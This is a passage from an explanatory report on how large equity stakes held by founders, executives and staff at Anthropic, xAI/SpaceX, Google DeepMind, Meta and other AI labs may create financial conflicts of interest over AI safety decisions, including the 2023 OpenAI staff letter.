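| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | 239.0 million | $19.8 billion | $30.1 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | 240.0 million | $19.9 billion | $30.2 billion |
| Christopher Olah | Head of interpretability research (how models work inside) | 239.5 million | $19.9 billion | $30.2 billion |

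At the December price, each founder's stake is worth about as much as Brockman's stake in OpenAI was when he testified. A 10% fall in the price would cost each of them about $3 billion. Dario Amodei's salary is now $1.38 million, according to Financial Express (2026), so his stake is worth about 21,700 times that.

His shares are 3.2% of Anthropic's Class A stock, the ordinary voting shares that the public can buy. Counting the other share classes, options and stock units, he owns about 1.3% of the company. Brockman owns about 3.5% of OpenAI, but OpenAI was worth much less at its last completed deal than Anthropic is now.

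The table slightly overstates the stakes because each founder's total includes about 2.2 million options, which would cost at most about $40 million to exercise. Daniela Amodei's total also includes awards that belong to her husband, Holden Karnofsky. The table leaves out another 4.6 million shares that Dario Amodei can vote but that belong to donor-advised funds, which are accounts for money already set aside for charity.

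Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the listing, about 1.4% of what they held. At $83 a share, each founder's sale raised about $280 million before tax. It would have raised $250 million at $74, the middle of the price range. Together the founders sold 23.65 million shares. Mint reported the same total for all existing shareholders, so no other investor or employee can have sold shares in the offering itself. Anthropic and the founders raised $93.5 billion, including from extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, and the founders received about 2% of it.

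The $280 million is about 200 times Dario Amodei's salary, so he and the other founders presumably no longer need their remaining shares to live comfortably. But after selling 1.4% of a holding, a founder still gains or loses almost as much as before when the share price changes.

Their reported pay is small by comparison. Dario Amodei's package for 2025 was $17.96 million, including $654,167 in salary, about $13 million in new equity and $2.75 million for personal security. Over the second half of that year, the rise in Anthropic's share price added roughly $3 billion or more to the value of the shares he already owned, so his pay was less than 1% of what he gained.

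The founders' control of Anthropic doesn't depend on the size of these stakes. A company they own jointly holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and any four founders can decide how to cast those votes. Each founder keeps a say until they have sold or given away 98% of the stock they held at the listing, according to Mint.

### The finance chief and the board

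Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, joined in April 2024 and received 14 million options with an exercise price of $1.30. The prospectus lists him as holding about 9.5 million shares, nearly all of them options he could exercise by the end of November. At $83 a share, they were worth about $775 million, or about 620 times his salary of $1.25 million.

Rao sold nothing in the offering, but on 27 November he sold 830,000 shares at an average of $90.60, for $75.2 million. A week later the same shares would have brought in about $105 million.

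The directors, who are supposed to supervise the people with the large stakes, hold far less. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, and Christopher Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, each had 9,410 stock units before the listing, worth about $1.2 million at the December price. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, had 176,050 shares, worth about $22 million. Yasmin Razavi has no Anthropic stock in her own name, but she is a partner at Spark Capital, a venture firm that manages funds that own some.

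Hastings also set up a donor-advised fund that expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering. Any gain on those shares would go to charity rather than to him. Under a new policy, outside directors will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in RSUs, plus fees for committee work, so about three quarters of their basic pay will depend on the share price. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors through a share that carries no claim on the company's profits, so the trust gains nothing from that share when the price rises.

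### Rebuilding the $232 billion

The $232 billion that news reports gave for the equity of Anthropic's staff, or $44 million each, ignores the exercise price of their options. Subtracting that price from the value of the 1.77 billion options, and then adding the 1.03 billion RSUs, gives:

1.77 billion × ($83 − $2.91) + 1.03 billion × $83 ≈ $227 billion

That comes to about $43 million per employee.

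At $83 a share, the options alone come to $142 billion. Anthropic's own figure of $119 billion is lower because it uses the board's estimate of the share price seven weeks before the listing. That figure implies a price of about $70. This is consistent with the $71.43 that Protos inferred, because the rounded inputs to Protos's calculation allow any price from $69.52 to $73.35.

Much of the $227 billion did not yet belong to employees. Going by the figures in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*, 61% of the gains on options had vested by the end of September, up from 51% three months earlier. If the same proportion applied at the listing, the vested options were worth about $87 billion at $83 a share.

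The RSUs were mostly unvested. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic would have recorded a cost of $2.9 billion for them if it had listed on 30 June, while its total unrecorded RSU cost was $23.7 billion. Staff had therefore earned roughly an eighth of the RSUs, measured by cost, which would be worth about $10 billion at the listing price. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the oldest RSUs have had the longest to vest and cost the least when Anthropic granted them. On these assumptions, the vested part of the pool was around $100 billion, less than half the headline total.

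The pool includes former employees' options but leaves out shares that staff already own. The prospectus figures reported in the press don't include the number of those shares, but it is probably large, since staff and other holders sold 180 million shares in April 2026 alone.

According to Mint (2026), the $232 billion doesn't include the founders. It does leave out nearly all their shares, which they own outright, but it probably includes their options. The seven founders have about 2.2 million options each, or about 15 million together, which is less than 1% of the 1.77 billion.

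At $126, the same options and RSUs would be worth about $348 billion, or $66 million per employee. A 10% change in the share price would add or remove about $35 billion. The seven founders' shares are worth about $211 billion at that price, around three fifths of the value of the entire staff's awards.

### Why Hill and Sacra disagree

Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that about 5,100 Anthropic employees, or 96% of the staff, have equity worth more than $1 million. It estimates that about 2,800 have more than $10 million and about 600 have more than $100 million. Sacra estimates that roughly 2,800 current and former employees could have at least $1 million, about as many as Hill puts above $10 million.

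Most of the gap probably comes from vesting. Sacra counts only vested equity, while Hill appears to count everything an employee has been promised. A recruit who joined in May 2026 with $1 million of RSUs, priced at that month's $58.90, would have received about 17,000 units, worth $1.4 million at the listing price. Hill would count this person as a millionaire. But if a quarter of the units vest each year, only about $176,000 worth would have vested after six months, so Sacra would not.

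Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by September 2026, so at least four in five had worked there for less than two years.

Two other differences between the estimates are too small to explain a gap of 2,300 people. Sacra assumed a valuation of $1.35 trillion, a tenth below the listing valuation, which lowers its count slightly. It also included former employees, which raises the count.

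Hill's numbers are possible given the totals in the prospectus. If 600 people have $100 million each, another 2,200 have $10 million each and another 2,300 have $1 million each, the total is $84 billion, well below the $227 billion available. But many other distributions would also fit. CNBC reported investors' estimates that at least 400 early employees have more than $100 million each, a minimum not far below Hill's 600.

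Sacra's count is better for judging how many people are already rich enough to leave, and Hill's for judging how many would lose a lot if the share price fell or they resigned. If Hill is right, the median employee's equity was worth just over $10 million at the listing, about a quarter of the average. SpaceX's listing in June reportedly made only about a fifth of its staff millionaires.

### Hiring date and rank

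The date someone joined affects their stake more than their job does. Weinberg's *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* describes a *New York Times* analysis of the prospectus, which found that an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would now, on average, have options on about $66 million of stock. The same calculation works for other dates, using the exercise prices reported by Financial Express and International Business Times and the value Protos calculated for the summer's RSUs.

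| When the employee received the equity | Price of a share at the time | What $1 million of stock became at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2023 | $0.52 | $160 million |
| 2024 | About $1.26 | $66 million |
| June 2025 | $2.38 | $35 million |
| February 2026 | $17.66 | $4.7 million |
| July to September 2026 | About $64 | $1.3 million |

Each person in the first four rows would have to pay $1 million to exercise the options. The last row shows RSUs, which cost nothing to collect.

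The exercise prices may also understate what the shares were worth when the options were granted. In June 2025 Dario Amodei received options with an exercise price of $2.38, but Anthropic valued the RSUs it gave him that month at about $5.39 each. If a share was worth $5.39, an option to buy it for $2.38 was already worth at least $3. The difference may be because companies often raise their old share valuations when they prepare to list. At $5.39 a share, $1 million of stock in June 2025 would have grown to about $15 million by the listing, not $35 million.

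Anthropic advertised in May 2024 for an administrative business partner, a support role, at a salary of $140,000 to $190,000 plus equity. If the person hired received options on $100,000 of stock, those options would have been worth about $6.5 million at the listing. A senior researcher who joined in the summer of 2026 would have needed RSUs worth $5 million on arrival to match that. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, told CNN that joining early mattered more than being senior, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*.

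A conflict of interest is more serious when the person who has it also has power over safety decisions, so the most serious conflicts are likely among people who joined early and now run an important part of the company.

Nicholas Joseph, an early employee responsible for training Anthropic's models, is one of these people. In July 2026 he signed a petition urging the US government to lead an effort to "pace" AI development, and wrote that a rapid acceleration in capabilities might be dangerous for society. A slowdown could reduce the value of his shares, so he was arguing against his financial interest. But the petition was for industry-wide action, which would have hurt Anthropic less than slowing down alone, and signing it didn't require him to give up any equity.

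Benson also said that very few people leave Anthropic, and that staff understand what they would give up by going. Someone who joined in 2024 on a typical four-year vesting schedule could still lose tens of millions of dollars in unvested options by leaving.

### Sales in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's staff had two main chances to sell shares before the listing. The first was the 2025 buyback, in which Anthropic itself bought several hundred million dollars of shares, with a limit of $2 million a person.

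The Amodeis took part in the buyback and seem to have sold as much as the rules allowed. The prospectus doesn't state how many shares they sold, but it counts $1.15 million from the buyback as part of each one's pay for 2025. Companies usually count a buyback as pay only to the extent that the price exceeds what the shares are worth. Anthropic paid $5.61 a share, the price investors had paid in March, while the exercise price of its options suggests that it valued ordinary shares at $2.38. At $5.61 a share, the $2 million limit allows a sale of about 356,500 shares, and the $3.23 premium on each adds up to $1.15 million.

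Anyone who sold the maximum in 2025 gave up shares worth about $45 million in December 2026. Selling was still sensible for an employee with few other savings, since nobody could know that the price would rise more than twentyfold.

The second sale, in April 2026, was much larger. Current and former staff and other selected shareholders sold 179.9 million shares for $4.66 billion, about 1.2% of the company at its February valuation. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky were among the sellers. OpenAI's staff sold a similar proportion of their company in each of their three large sales.

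Staff could probably have sold more. Investors had offered to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of stock, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report that cites the news site The Information. The report suggests that some employees chose to wait for the listing. If so, they have gained by waiting so far, because the shares that others sold for $4.66 billion were worth about $22.7 billion by 4 December. Waiting also kept more of their wealth in a company whose risks some of them were responsible for judging.

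### What staff can sell, and when

Anthropic let staff other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, rather than imposing the usual lock-up in full. They can sell up to another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results early next year. The terms differ between holders, and MarketBeat reported that another batch of shares would become available for sale on 15 December.

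An employee with 100,000 shares could have sold 10,000 on the first day, for $1.1 million at the opening price or $970,000 at the close. The other 90,000 shares were worth $8.7 million at the close. On 27 November, Rao sold about 8.7% of the holding listed in the prospectus, within the 10% limit. It is not clear how many other employees sold.

After those two opportunities, most employees must sell through a 10b5-1 plan. They can set one up only during a five-day window around each set of quarterly results. Many must then wait 60 days before the first sale, twice the legal minimum.

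Other large technology companies usually reserve these plans for senior executives, according to Teresa Greenip, a wealth adviser to Anthropic employees. She told *Business Insider* that requiring them more widely could make it easier for executives to discuss confidential financial information with staff. Employees can't cancel a planned sale, or rush one through, in response to what they hear.

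The same rule gives an employee who discovers a serious safety problem a financial reason to hope it stays out of the news until their next sale date.

Executives are also not allowed to hedge their shares, for example by buying contracts that pay out when the price falls, or to use them as security for loans. A founder can therefore reduce their exposure to the share price only by selling or giving away shares. Other employees may be able to borrow against their stock, which would give them cash without reducing their exposure.

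### Matched donations and pledges

Anthropic encourages its staff to give shares to charity by matching their gifts with shares of its own. Employees who were offered jobs before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company donates three for every one they give. Later recruits can pledge up to a quarter, and the company matches them one for one. About half of all employees take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* (2026).

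If an early employee with 100,000 vested shares donates 50,000 of them, Anthropic adds 150,000, so the charities receive 200,000 shares, worth $25 million at the December price. The employee's own stake falls by half, from $12.6 million to $6.3 million. The employee may still care about the share price for the charities' sake, because the value of the gift depends on it until they sell.

Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that staff made before the end of September. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimate that, at about $95 a share, staff have pledged about $23 billion and the company will add about $53 billion. The ratio implies that early staff, who get a threefold match, made about two thirds of the pledges. At that price, $23 billion is about 240 million shares, equivalent to less than a tenth of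 the options and RSUs outstanding.

Staff have so far donated only part of what they pledged. Anthropic matched the donations they made in August 2026 with about 28 million shares, so staff gave roughly 9 million to 28 million shares that month, depending on how many of those shares qualified for the threefold match.

TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Some organisations that study the risks of AI could then depend on gifts of stock from people at one of the companies they study, which would give them a conflict of interest too, even if none of their staff own shares.

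Pledging also brings some voting power inside Anthropic. Employees have Class E shares, which have no financial value but carry votes on certain matters, and the number each person gets depends almost entirely on how much they have pledged. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Anthropic has put 847 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a subsidiary called the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The board can choose to add up to 2% more each time the share price rises by another 50%. The first threshold is $124.50, and the price on 4 December was already just above it. At the 4 December price, the fund's shares were worth about $107 billion.

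The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, and the parts with published numbers add up to about 18%. The founders' pledges are the largest part, at about 8% of the company, but they are voluntary and revocable.

Even if Dario Amodei gave away 80% of his current holding, he would still have about 47 million shares, worth about $6 billion at the December price. A 10% fall in the share price would cost him about $600 million, and his stake would be worth more than 4,000 times his salary.

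## xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta: stakes paid in a larger company's stock

OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so bad news about their models hurts the whole company. xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to larger groups, and their staff receive stock in a company that also launches rockets, runs a search engine or sells advertising. A dollar of that stock is less sensitive to a judgment about AI than a dollar of stock in OpenAI or Anthropic.

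A simple formula gives the size of this dilution:

loss = stake × AI's share of the group's value × percentage fall in the value of the AI business

Suppose a company delays a model and its AI business loses 10% of its value. An employee with $5 million of stock in a company that does only AI loses $500,000. If AI makes up a fifth of a larger group's value, an employee with $5 million of the group's stock loses $100,000, and would need $25 million of it to lose $500,000.

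The formula assumes that the rest of the group keeps its value when the AI business does badly. Outsiders also have to guess how much of the company's value comes from AI, because the stock price covers the whole company.

### xAI's share sale and its merger with SpaceX

Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in 2023. In March 2025, xAI took over his social network X in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. At those valuations, X made up 29% of the value of xAI employees' stakes after the deal.

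That June, xAI launched a $300 million tender offer that let staff sell shares to new investors at the same combined valuation of $113 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk's xAI seeks $113bn valuation in share sale* (2025). The sale came to about 0.3% of the company, compared with around 1% for each of OpenAI's three large sales. Shanthi M (2025), in *Elon Musk's xAI Reportedly Snags Backing From Dozens Of PE Investors*, cites a *New York Times* report that about two dozen firms, including Sequoia Capital and TPG, put in $250 million.

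The $113 billion price is weaker evidence of value than it looks. Musk was on both sides of the deal that set it, and many of the firms that then invested at that price had already invested in Tesla or SpaceX, his car and rocket companies.

In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Wang reported in *SpaceX, xAI set share exchange ratio at 0.1433, source says* that xAI's shareholders would receive 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, and that some xAI executives could take $75.46 a share in cash instead. SpaceX split its shares five for one in May, so one xAI share is now equivalent to about 0.72 SpaceX shares.

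The table follows 100,000 xAI shares through the merger and SpaceX's stock-market listing in June.

| What the holder of 100,000 xAI shares had | Value |
|---|---|
| Cash, for an executive who chose it | $7.5 million |
| 71,650 SpaceX shares at the price implied by the merger ($105) | $7.5 million |
| The same shares at the listing price ($135) | $9.7 million |
| The same shares at the close of the first day (about $161) | $11.5 million |

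An executive who took cash for all their shares gave up about $2 million by the time of the listing, but ended their conflict of interest over xAI's share price. Wang's report doesn't give the number of executives who took only cash.

For everyone else, the merger changed what their stake depended on. An engineer with $5 million of xAI stock had $5 million of SpaceX stock afterwards, but at the merger valuations only $1 million of it depended on the value of xAI and X, with the rest tied to SpaceX's rockets and its satellite internet service, Starlink.

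### The SpaceX listing

SpaceX listed on Nasdaq on 12 June 2026 at $135 a share, which valued it at $1.77 trillion (Moriarty, 2026, *SpaceX's first employee says historic $1.7T IPO will be 'life-changing'*, published on the eve of trading). *SpaceX IPO Creates 4400 New Millionaires as Stock Surges in Record Debut* (International Business Times) reports that the company raised $75 billion, then a record for a listing, and that its shares rose about 19% on the first day.

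The best-known figure for employees comes from Hill, the marketplace whose estimates for Anthropic appeared above. According to Financial Express' *Musk's SpaceX IPO may create 4,400 new millionaires*, Hill estimated that more than 4,400 current and former employees would have at least $1 million of stock at the listing price, and about 400 of them at least $100 million. Space Daily's *In a single afternoon on the Nasdaq* (2026) gives the same numbers but credits them to Hiive, another marketplace for private shares. Both articles are probably reporting the same estimate, so the second doesn't confirm the first.

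Probably less than a fifth of SpaceX's current staff became millionaires, compared with Hill's figure of 96% for Anthropic. News reports often get a fifth by dividing the 4,400 by SpaceX's roughly 22,000 employees, but the 4,400 includes people who had left.

Most of SpaceX's millionaires probably don't work on AI, since the company had been granting stock to rocket engineers, welders and support staff for years before it bought xAI. Trevor Hise, a launch engineer who joined in 2011 and stayed for 12 years, received more than 100,000 shares, worth at least $13.5 million at the listing price. Gavin Petit, who joined in 2012, sold some of his shares privately and kept more than 50,000, worth at least $6.75 million.

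If xAI and X make up a fifth of SpaceX's value, about $2.7 million of Hise's stake depends on them. He left before the merger and had no part in the decision to buy an AI company. The merger therefore weakened the financial interest that xAI's staff have in AI and gave thousands of people who build rockets a small interest in it.

Most of SpaceX's existing shareholders agreed to a 180-day lock-up that ends in the second week of December 2026, with some shares released earlier on set dates. Some shareholders agreed to hold part of their stock until SpaceX publishes its results for the second quarter of 2027.

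SpaceX also let some employees buy more stock. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of its prospectus, reserved up to 5% of the shares in the offering for certain employees and people chosen by its executives, at the listing price. If they bought the full amount, they paid about $3.75 billion for shares that were worth about $700 million more by the end of the first day. Under a separate plan, US employees can buy up to $25,000 of stock a year at a discount of up to 15%.

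### How much of SpaceX is AI

The merger terms valued xAI and X at 20% of the group. Their share varies widely across the business figures in the prospectus.

| | Space | Connectivity (mainly Starlink) | AI (including X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.1 billion | $11.4 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Capital spending in 2025 | $3.8 billion | $4.2 billion | $12.7 billion |
| Capital spending, January to March 2026 | $1.1 billion | $1.3 billion | $7.7 billion |

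AI brought in 17% of the group's revenue in 2025, some of it from advertising on X, and took 61% of capital spending that year and 76% in the first three months of 2026. The AI business made an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, while the whole group lost $2.6 billion, so the group would have made an operating profit without AI.

SpaceX puts three quarters of its capital spending into AI, so it expects much of its future value to come from there. Investors who paid $135 a share may have expected the same, in which case the share price would fall by more than the 20% figure suggests if the AI business failed. But slowing down would also save a great deal of money, so a delay could raise or lower SpaceX's share price. A delay is much more likely to hurt Anthropic, whose revenue comes from its models.

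### Musk's stake

The prospectus lists 6.4 billion shares under Musk's name. About a fifth of them are awards he may never earn, and 350 million are options.

| Part of the holding | Shares | Value at $135 | What Musk must still do to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares already owned, mostly through trusts that he controls | 4.77 billion | $643 billion | Nothing |
| Options with an exercise price of $8.40 | 350 million | $44 billion | Pay $2.9 billion to exercise them |
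| Award tied to Mars | 1 billion | $135 billion | Reach market-value targets and settle a million people on Mars |
| Award tied to data centres in space | 302 million | $41 billion | Reach market-value targets and build vast computing capacity off Earth |

Without the two awards, his stake was worth about $688 billion at the listing price, some 23 times Greg Brockman's stake in OpenAI. A 10% fall in the share price would cost him about $69 billion. The stake was nearly 13 million times his 2025 salary of $54,080, though a salary that small doesn't reflect what he earns or needs.

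Space Daily reported that the first day of trading made Musk the first person worth $1 trillion on paper. At that day's closing price, his SpaceX shares and vested options were worth about $820 billion, so the $1 trillion must also include other assets, such as his roughly 20% stake in Tesla, or the unvested awards.

Musk still has a large financial interest in xAI even though it is only part of SpaceX. If xAI and X make up a fifth of SpaceX, a 10% fall in their value would cost him about $14 billion, more than four times what an Anthropic founder would lose if all of Anthropic fell by 10%.

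Musk's award for data centres in space ties him to AI more directly. xAI first granted it in November 2025, when it depended only on xAI's valuation. Musk had earned about 25 million shares from it by March 2026, when SpaceX cancelled the award and those shares and replaced them with the current version. This version pays out in 12 equal parts as SpaceX's market value rises from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion, but only if SpaceX also completes data centres off Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. xAI's two existing data-centre sites provide about one gigawatt, a hundred-thousandth of that.

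If SpaceX met every condition and the number of shares stayed the same, the award would be worth around $150 billion. Musk already owns so much stock that the award probably makes little difference to him. Still, the award depends on an enormous expansion of AI computing, and a government limit on computing power would make that condition impossible to meet.

Musk also has far more control than the leaders of the other companies. Before the listing he held 85% of the votes. Only holders of Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he has nearly all of those shares. No Anthropic founder can act alone like this. His conflict of interest is unusually severe because he has so much discretion and so little accountability.

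He can't sell any of the stake for now, because his lock-up lasts 366 days and has no early release dates. Unlike Anthropic's executives, he has been able to borrow against his stock, though SpaceX lists only about 238,000 of his shares, worth $32 million, as security for personal debt.

### Other insiders and xAI's departed founders

SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, had about 12.6 million shares before the listing, worth $1.7 billion at the listing price of $135. In 2025 she took 19,650 RSUs, worth $2.65 million at that price, in place of about $727,000 of her salary. Her remaining cash salary was about $353,000, so her stake was worth roughly 4,800 times her cash pay. If she had taken her whole salary in cash, it would have been worth about 1,600 times her cash pay.

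Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director, has a second interest in AI. He runs Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose funds owned 503 million SpaceX shares, worth $68 billion, most of which presumably belongs to the funds' investors. Valor also leases computing equipment to xAI under three agreements worth $20.2 billion in total, and had received $2.8 billion of that by the end of April 2026. SpaceX's board doesn't count Gracias as independent. SpaceX guarantees the lease payments, so a slowdown at xAI wouldn't stop the money Valor is already owed, but it could end the chance of further leases.

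The prospectus lists shareholdings only for directors, senior executives and owners of more than 5% of a class of voting shares. None of xAI's co-founders except Musk is on the list. Musk started the company with eleven colleagues. Kyle Kosic left for OpenAI in 2024, and five others, including Igor Babuschkin, Christian Szegedy and Jimmy Ba, had left by about a week after the merger closed.

How much stock xAI's departed co-founders kept depends on how much had vested and whether they sold, neither of which is public. A hypothetical co-founder who left with 0.5% of xAI would have had $1.25 billion of stock at the merger valuation and, after converting it to SpaceX stock, about $1.6 billion at the SpaceX listing. Like Sutskever with his OpenAI stake, the co-founder would still have a financial interest after leaving. But the value of the SpaceX stock would depend mostly on rockets and satellites,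 so these founders have less of a conflict of interest when they comment on Grok than Sutskever has when he comments on OpenAI.

### Google DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million (about $660 million at the time). Demis Hassabis, one of its three founders, still runs it. He would have needed to own more than 40% of DeepMind to receive as much from that sale as each Anthropic founder received from selling 1.4% of their shares in November 2026.

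Since the sale, DeepMind's staff have had no shares in DeepMind itself. They receive RSUs in Alphabet, Google's parent company. Once the units vest, they can sell the shares without waiting for a tender offer or a listing, except when company rules forbid trading. An Alphabet employee who still has a large holding of vested stock has therefore mostly chosen to keep it, and the unvested part ties them to the company.

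DeepMind's British subsidiary reported staff and related costs of about £105 million in 2016, £200 million in 2017, £398 million in 2018 and £468 million in 2019, according to its accounts at Companies House, the UK's company register. The cost per employee rose from roughly £260,000 in 2016, when the laboratory had about 400 employees, to around £500,000 (about $640,000) in 2019, when it was approaching 1,000 people.

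Those figures include costs other than pay, so the average employee received less. They also cover both cash and stock, whereas OpenAI's average of $1.5 million for 2025 is stock alone. The British accounts became a poorer guide to pay after DeepMind merged with Google Brain, another Google AI team, in 2023, because many of the combined laboratory's staff work for other Alphabet companies in California.

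Hassabis's pay is not public. US rules require Alphabet to disclose pay for only a few of its most senior executives, and up to 2025 he was not among them.

Google has paid much more than ordinary salaries to hire particular people. In August 2024 it agreed to pay $2.7 billion to license technology from Character.AI, a chatbot company, and to hire its co-founder Noam Shazeer, who had left Google three years earlier. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars. Money from a deal like this doesn't fall with Alphabet's share price, so it creates less of a conflict over later safety decisions than a stock grant of the same size, although it may well make the recipient feel loyal.

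DeepMind has also used contracts to keep people. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that some of DeepMind's British staff were under non-compete agreements lasting up to a year, during which the company kept paying them. Someone under such an agreement who resigned over a safety disagreement would still be paid during that period, but would lose unvested stock and couldn't move straight to a rival.

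Alphabet's other businesses seem to dilute its employees' stake in AI much less than the company's revenue suggests. Advertising brought in about three quarters of that revenue in 2024. But in February 2023, after Google's new chatbot, Bard, gave a wrong answer about a space telescope in a promotional video, Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day, roughly 8%. Bard had no meaningful revenue, but investors feared that a rival chatbot could take business from Google's search engine. An employee with $1 million of Alphabet stock lost about $80,000. The formula would give a loss that large only if investors thought AI affected most of the company.

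Alphabet's employees also have small indirect stakes in competing laboratories. SpaceX lists Google as a long-standing investor, and a Google executive, Donald Harrison, sits on SpaceX's board. Court filings reported in 2025 put Google's stake in Anthropic at 14%, though Anthropic has since issued many new shares. An industry-wide slowdown would therefore reduce Alphabet's stock price by lowering the value of these stakes as well as of its own models.

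### Meta's offers in 2025

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made about 98% of its revenue from advertising in 2024. In the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg set up a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and began personally recruiting for it. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the group.

In June, Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered members of his team "$100 million signing bonuses" and more than that in yearly pay. He had a reason to exaggerate, since offers are easier to turn down when they come from a rival that seems to be buying people. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who moved from OpenAI's Zurich office to Meta, called the claim that the three had received such bonuses "fake news". Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that only a few senior people could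 get offers on that scale, and that the sums weren't simply signing bonuses.

This dispute is partly about the term "signing bonus". A signing bonus is cash paid at the start, while most of the large packages consisted of stock that vests over several years.

Press reports describe a few individual packages in more detail:

- Ruoming Pang, who led the team building Apple's AI models, accepted a package worth more than $200 million over several years, according to Bloomberg.
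- Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million, according to the *New York Times*. Up to $100 million of it could come in the first year.
- Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, received an offer that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. He refused it.

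Meta did not publish the terms of these packages, and a spokesman called the account of Tulloch's offer "inaccurate and ridiculous". The $1.5 billion assumed top bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's share price, so it was the most he could have earned, not a sum Meta had promised. Tulloch joined Meta that October after all, on terms that neither side announced. The reports about Pang and Deitke are more credible because both men accepted their offers and the reported amounts depend less on future events, but these reports still rest on unnamed sources.

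If all of Deitke's $250 million were Meta stock, a 10% fall in the share price would cost him $25 million. A problem with one of Meta's models is unlikely to cause a fall that large, because advertisers would keep paying. A researcher with such a package probably has more to fear from losing the job and the unvested stock than from a safety finding lowering the share price. An unwelcome finding could still threaten a grant that depends on performance.

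Zuckerberg's position is closer to Musk's. He owns about 13% of Meta, a stake worth around $200 billion at 2025 prices, and controls a majority of the votes.

### Researchers who founded their own companies

Some leading researchers left for companies that work only on AI, where no other business dilutes their stake in it. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Investors valued it at $5 billion that September and at $32 billion in April 2025, although it had no product and said it would not release one until it had built a safe superintelligence.

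The sizes of the founders' stakes in Safe Superintelligence are not public. At the April 2025 valuation, a 10% stake was worth $3.2 billion, so Sutskever's $7 billion stake in OpenAI was worth more than his stake in Safe Superintelligence unless he owned more than about 22% of the company. CNBC reported that Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025 and that Sutskever turned it down. Gross then left to join Meta.

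Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab with several former colleagues. It raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in July 2025, and in November Bloomberg reported that it was discussing a new round at about $50 billion. Tulloch, a co-founder, would have needed a 12.5% stake at the July valuation to match the $1.5 billion Meta had reportedly offered him, but only 3% at $50 billion. Turning down the offer could have made financial sense if he expected the company to grow, so it is weak evidence of how much he cared about money.

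## Staff who risked or gave up their equity, 2023 to 2026

A few episodes since 2023 are better evidence of how money affects judgment than refused job offers are, because staff risked equity they already held, or were about to receive, in disputes over their company's behavior.

### The letter of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. At the time, employees were about to sell some of their profit participation units in a tender offer led by Thrive Capital. The offer valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier that year. It was due to close at the start of December, and the buyers had not yet sent the money, according to Fortune (2023).

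*Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported that by Monday evening more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman returned. The signatories also wanted every director to leave the board. Mind.ua's *Most OpenAI employees demand Altman's return, threaten to join Microsoft* adds that, according to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to anyone who wanted to follow Altman there.

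Staff had a clear financial reason to sign. Fortune thought the sale was "as good as dead" without Altman. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Thrive was pressing ahead on the assumption that it could get him back. If the price had dropped to the earlier valuation of about $29 billion, an employee with $2 million of units would have held about $670,000 worth. The units might have been worth nothing if most of the staff had left.

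But loyal colleagues would have signed the same letter. The board had told staff very little about why it dismissed Altman, and the company seemed about to fall apart. Salesforce was also trying to recruit employees, and Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, publicly offered to match their pay.

Few of them seem to have wanted to go to Microsoft, so the threat was at least partly a bluff. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) summarises interviews by *Business Insider*, in which current and former staff said they disliked the idea both because they thought Microsoft was slow and bureaucratic and because they might lose money.

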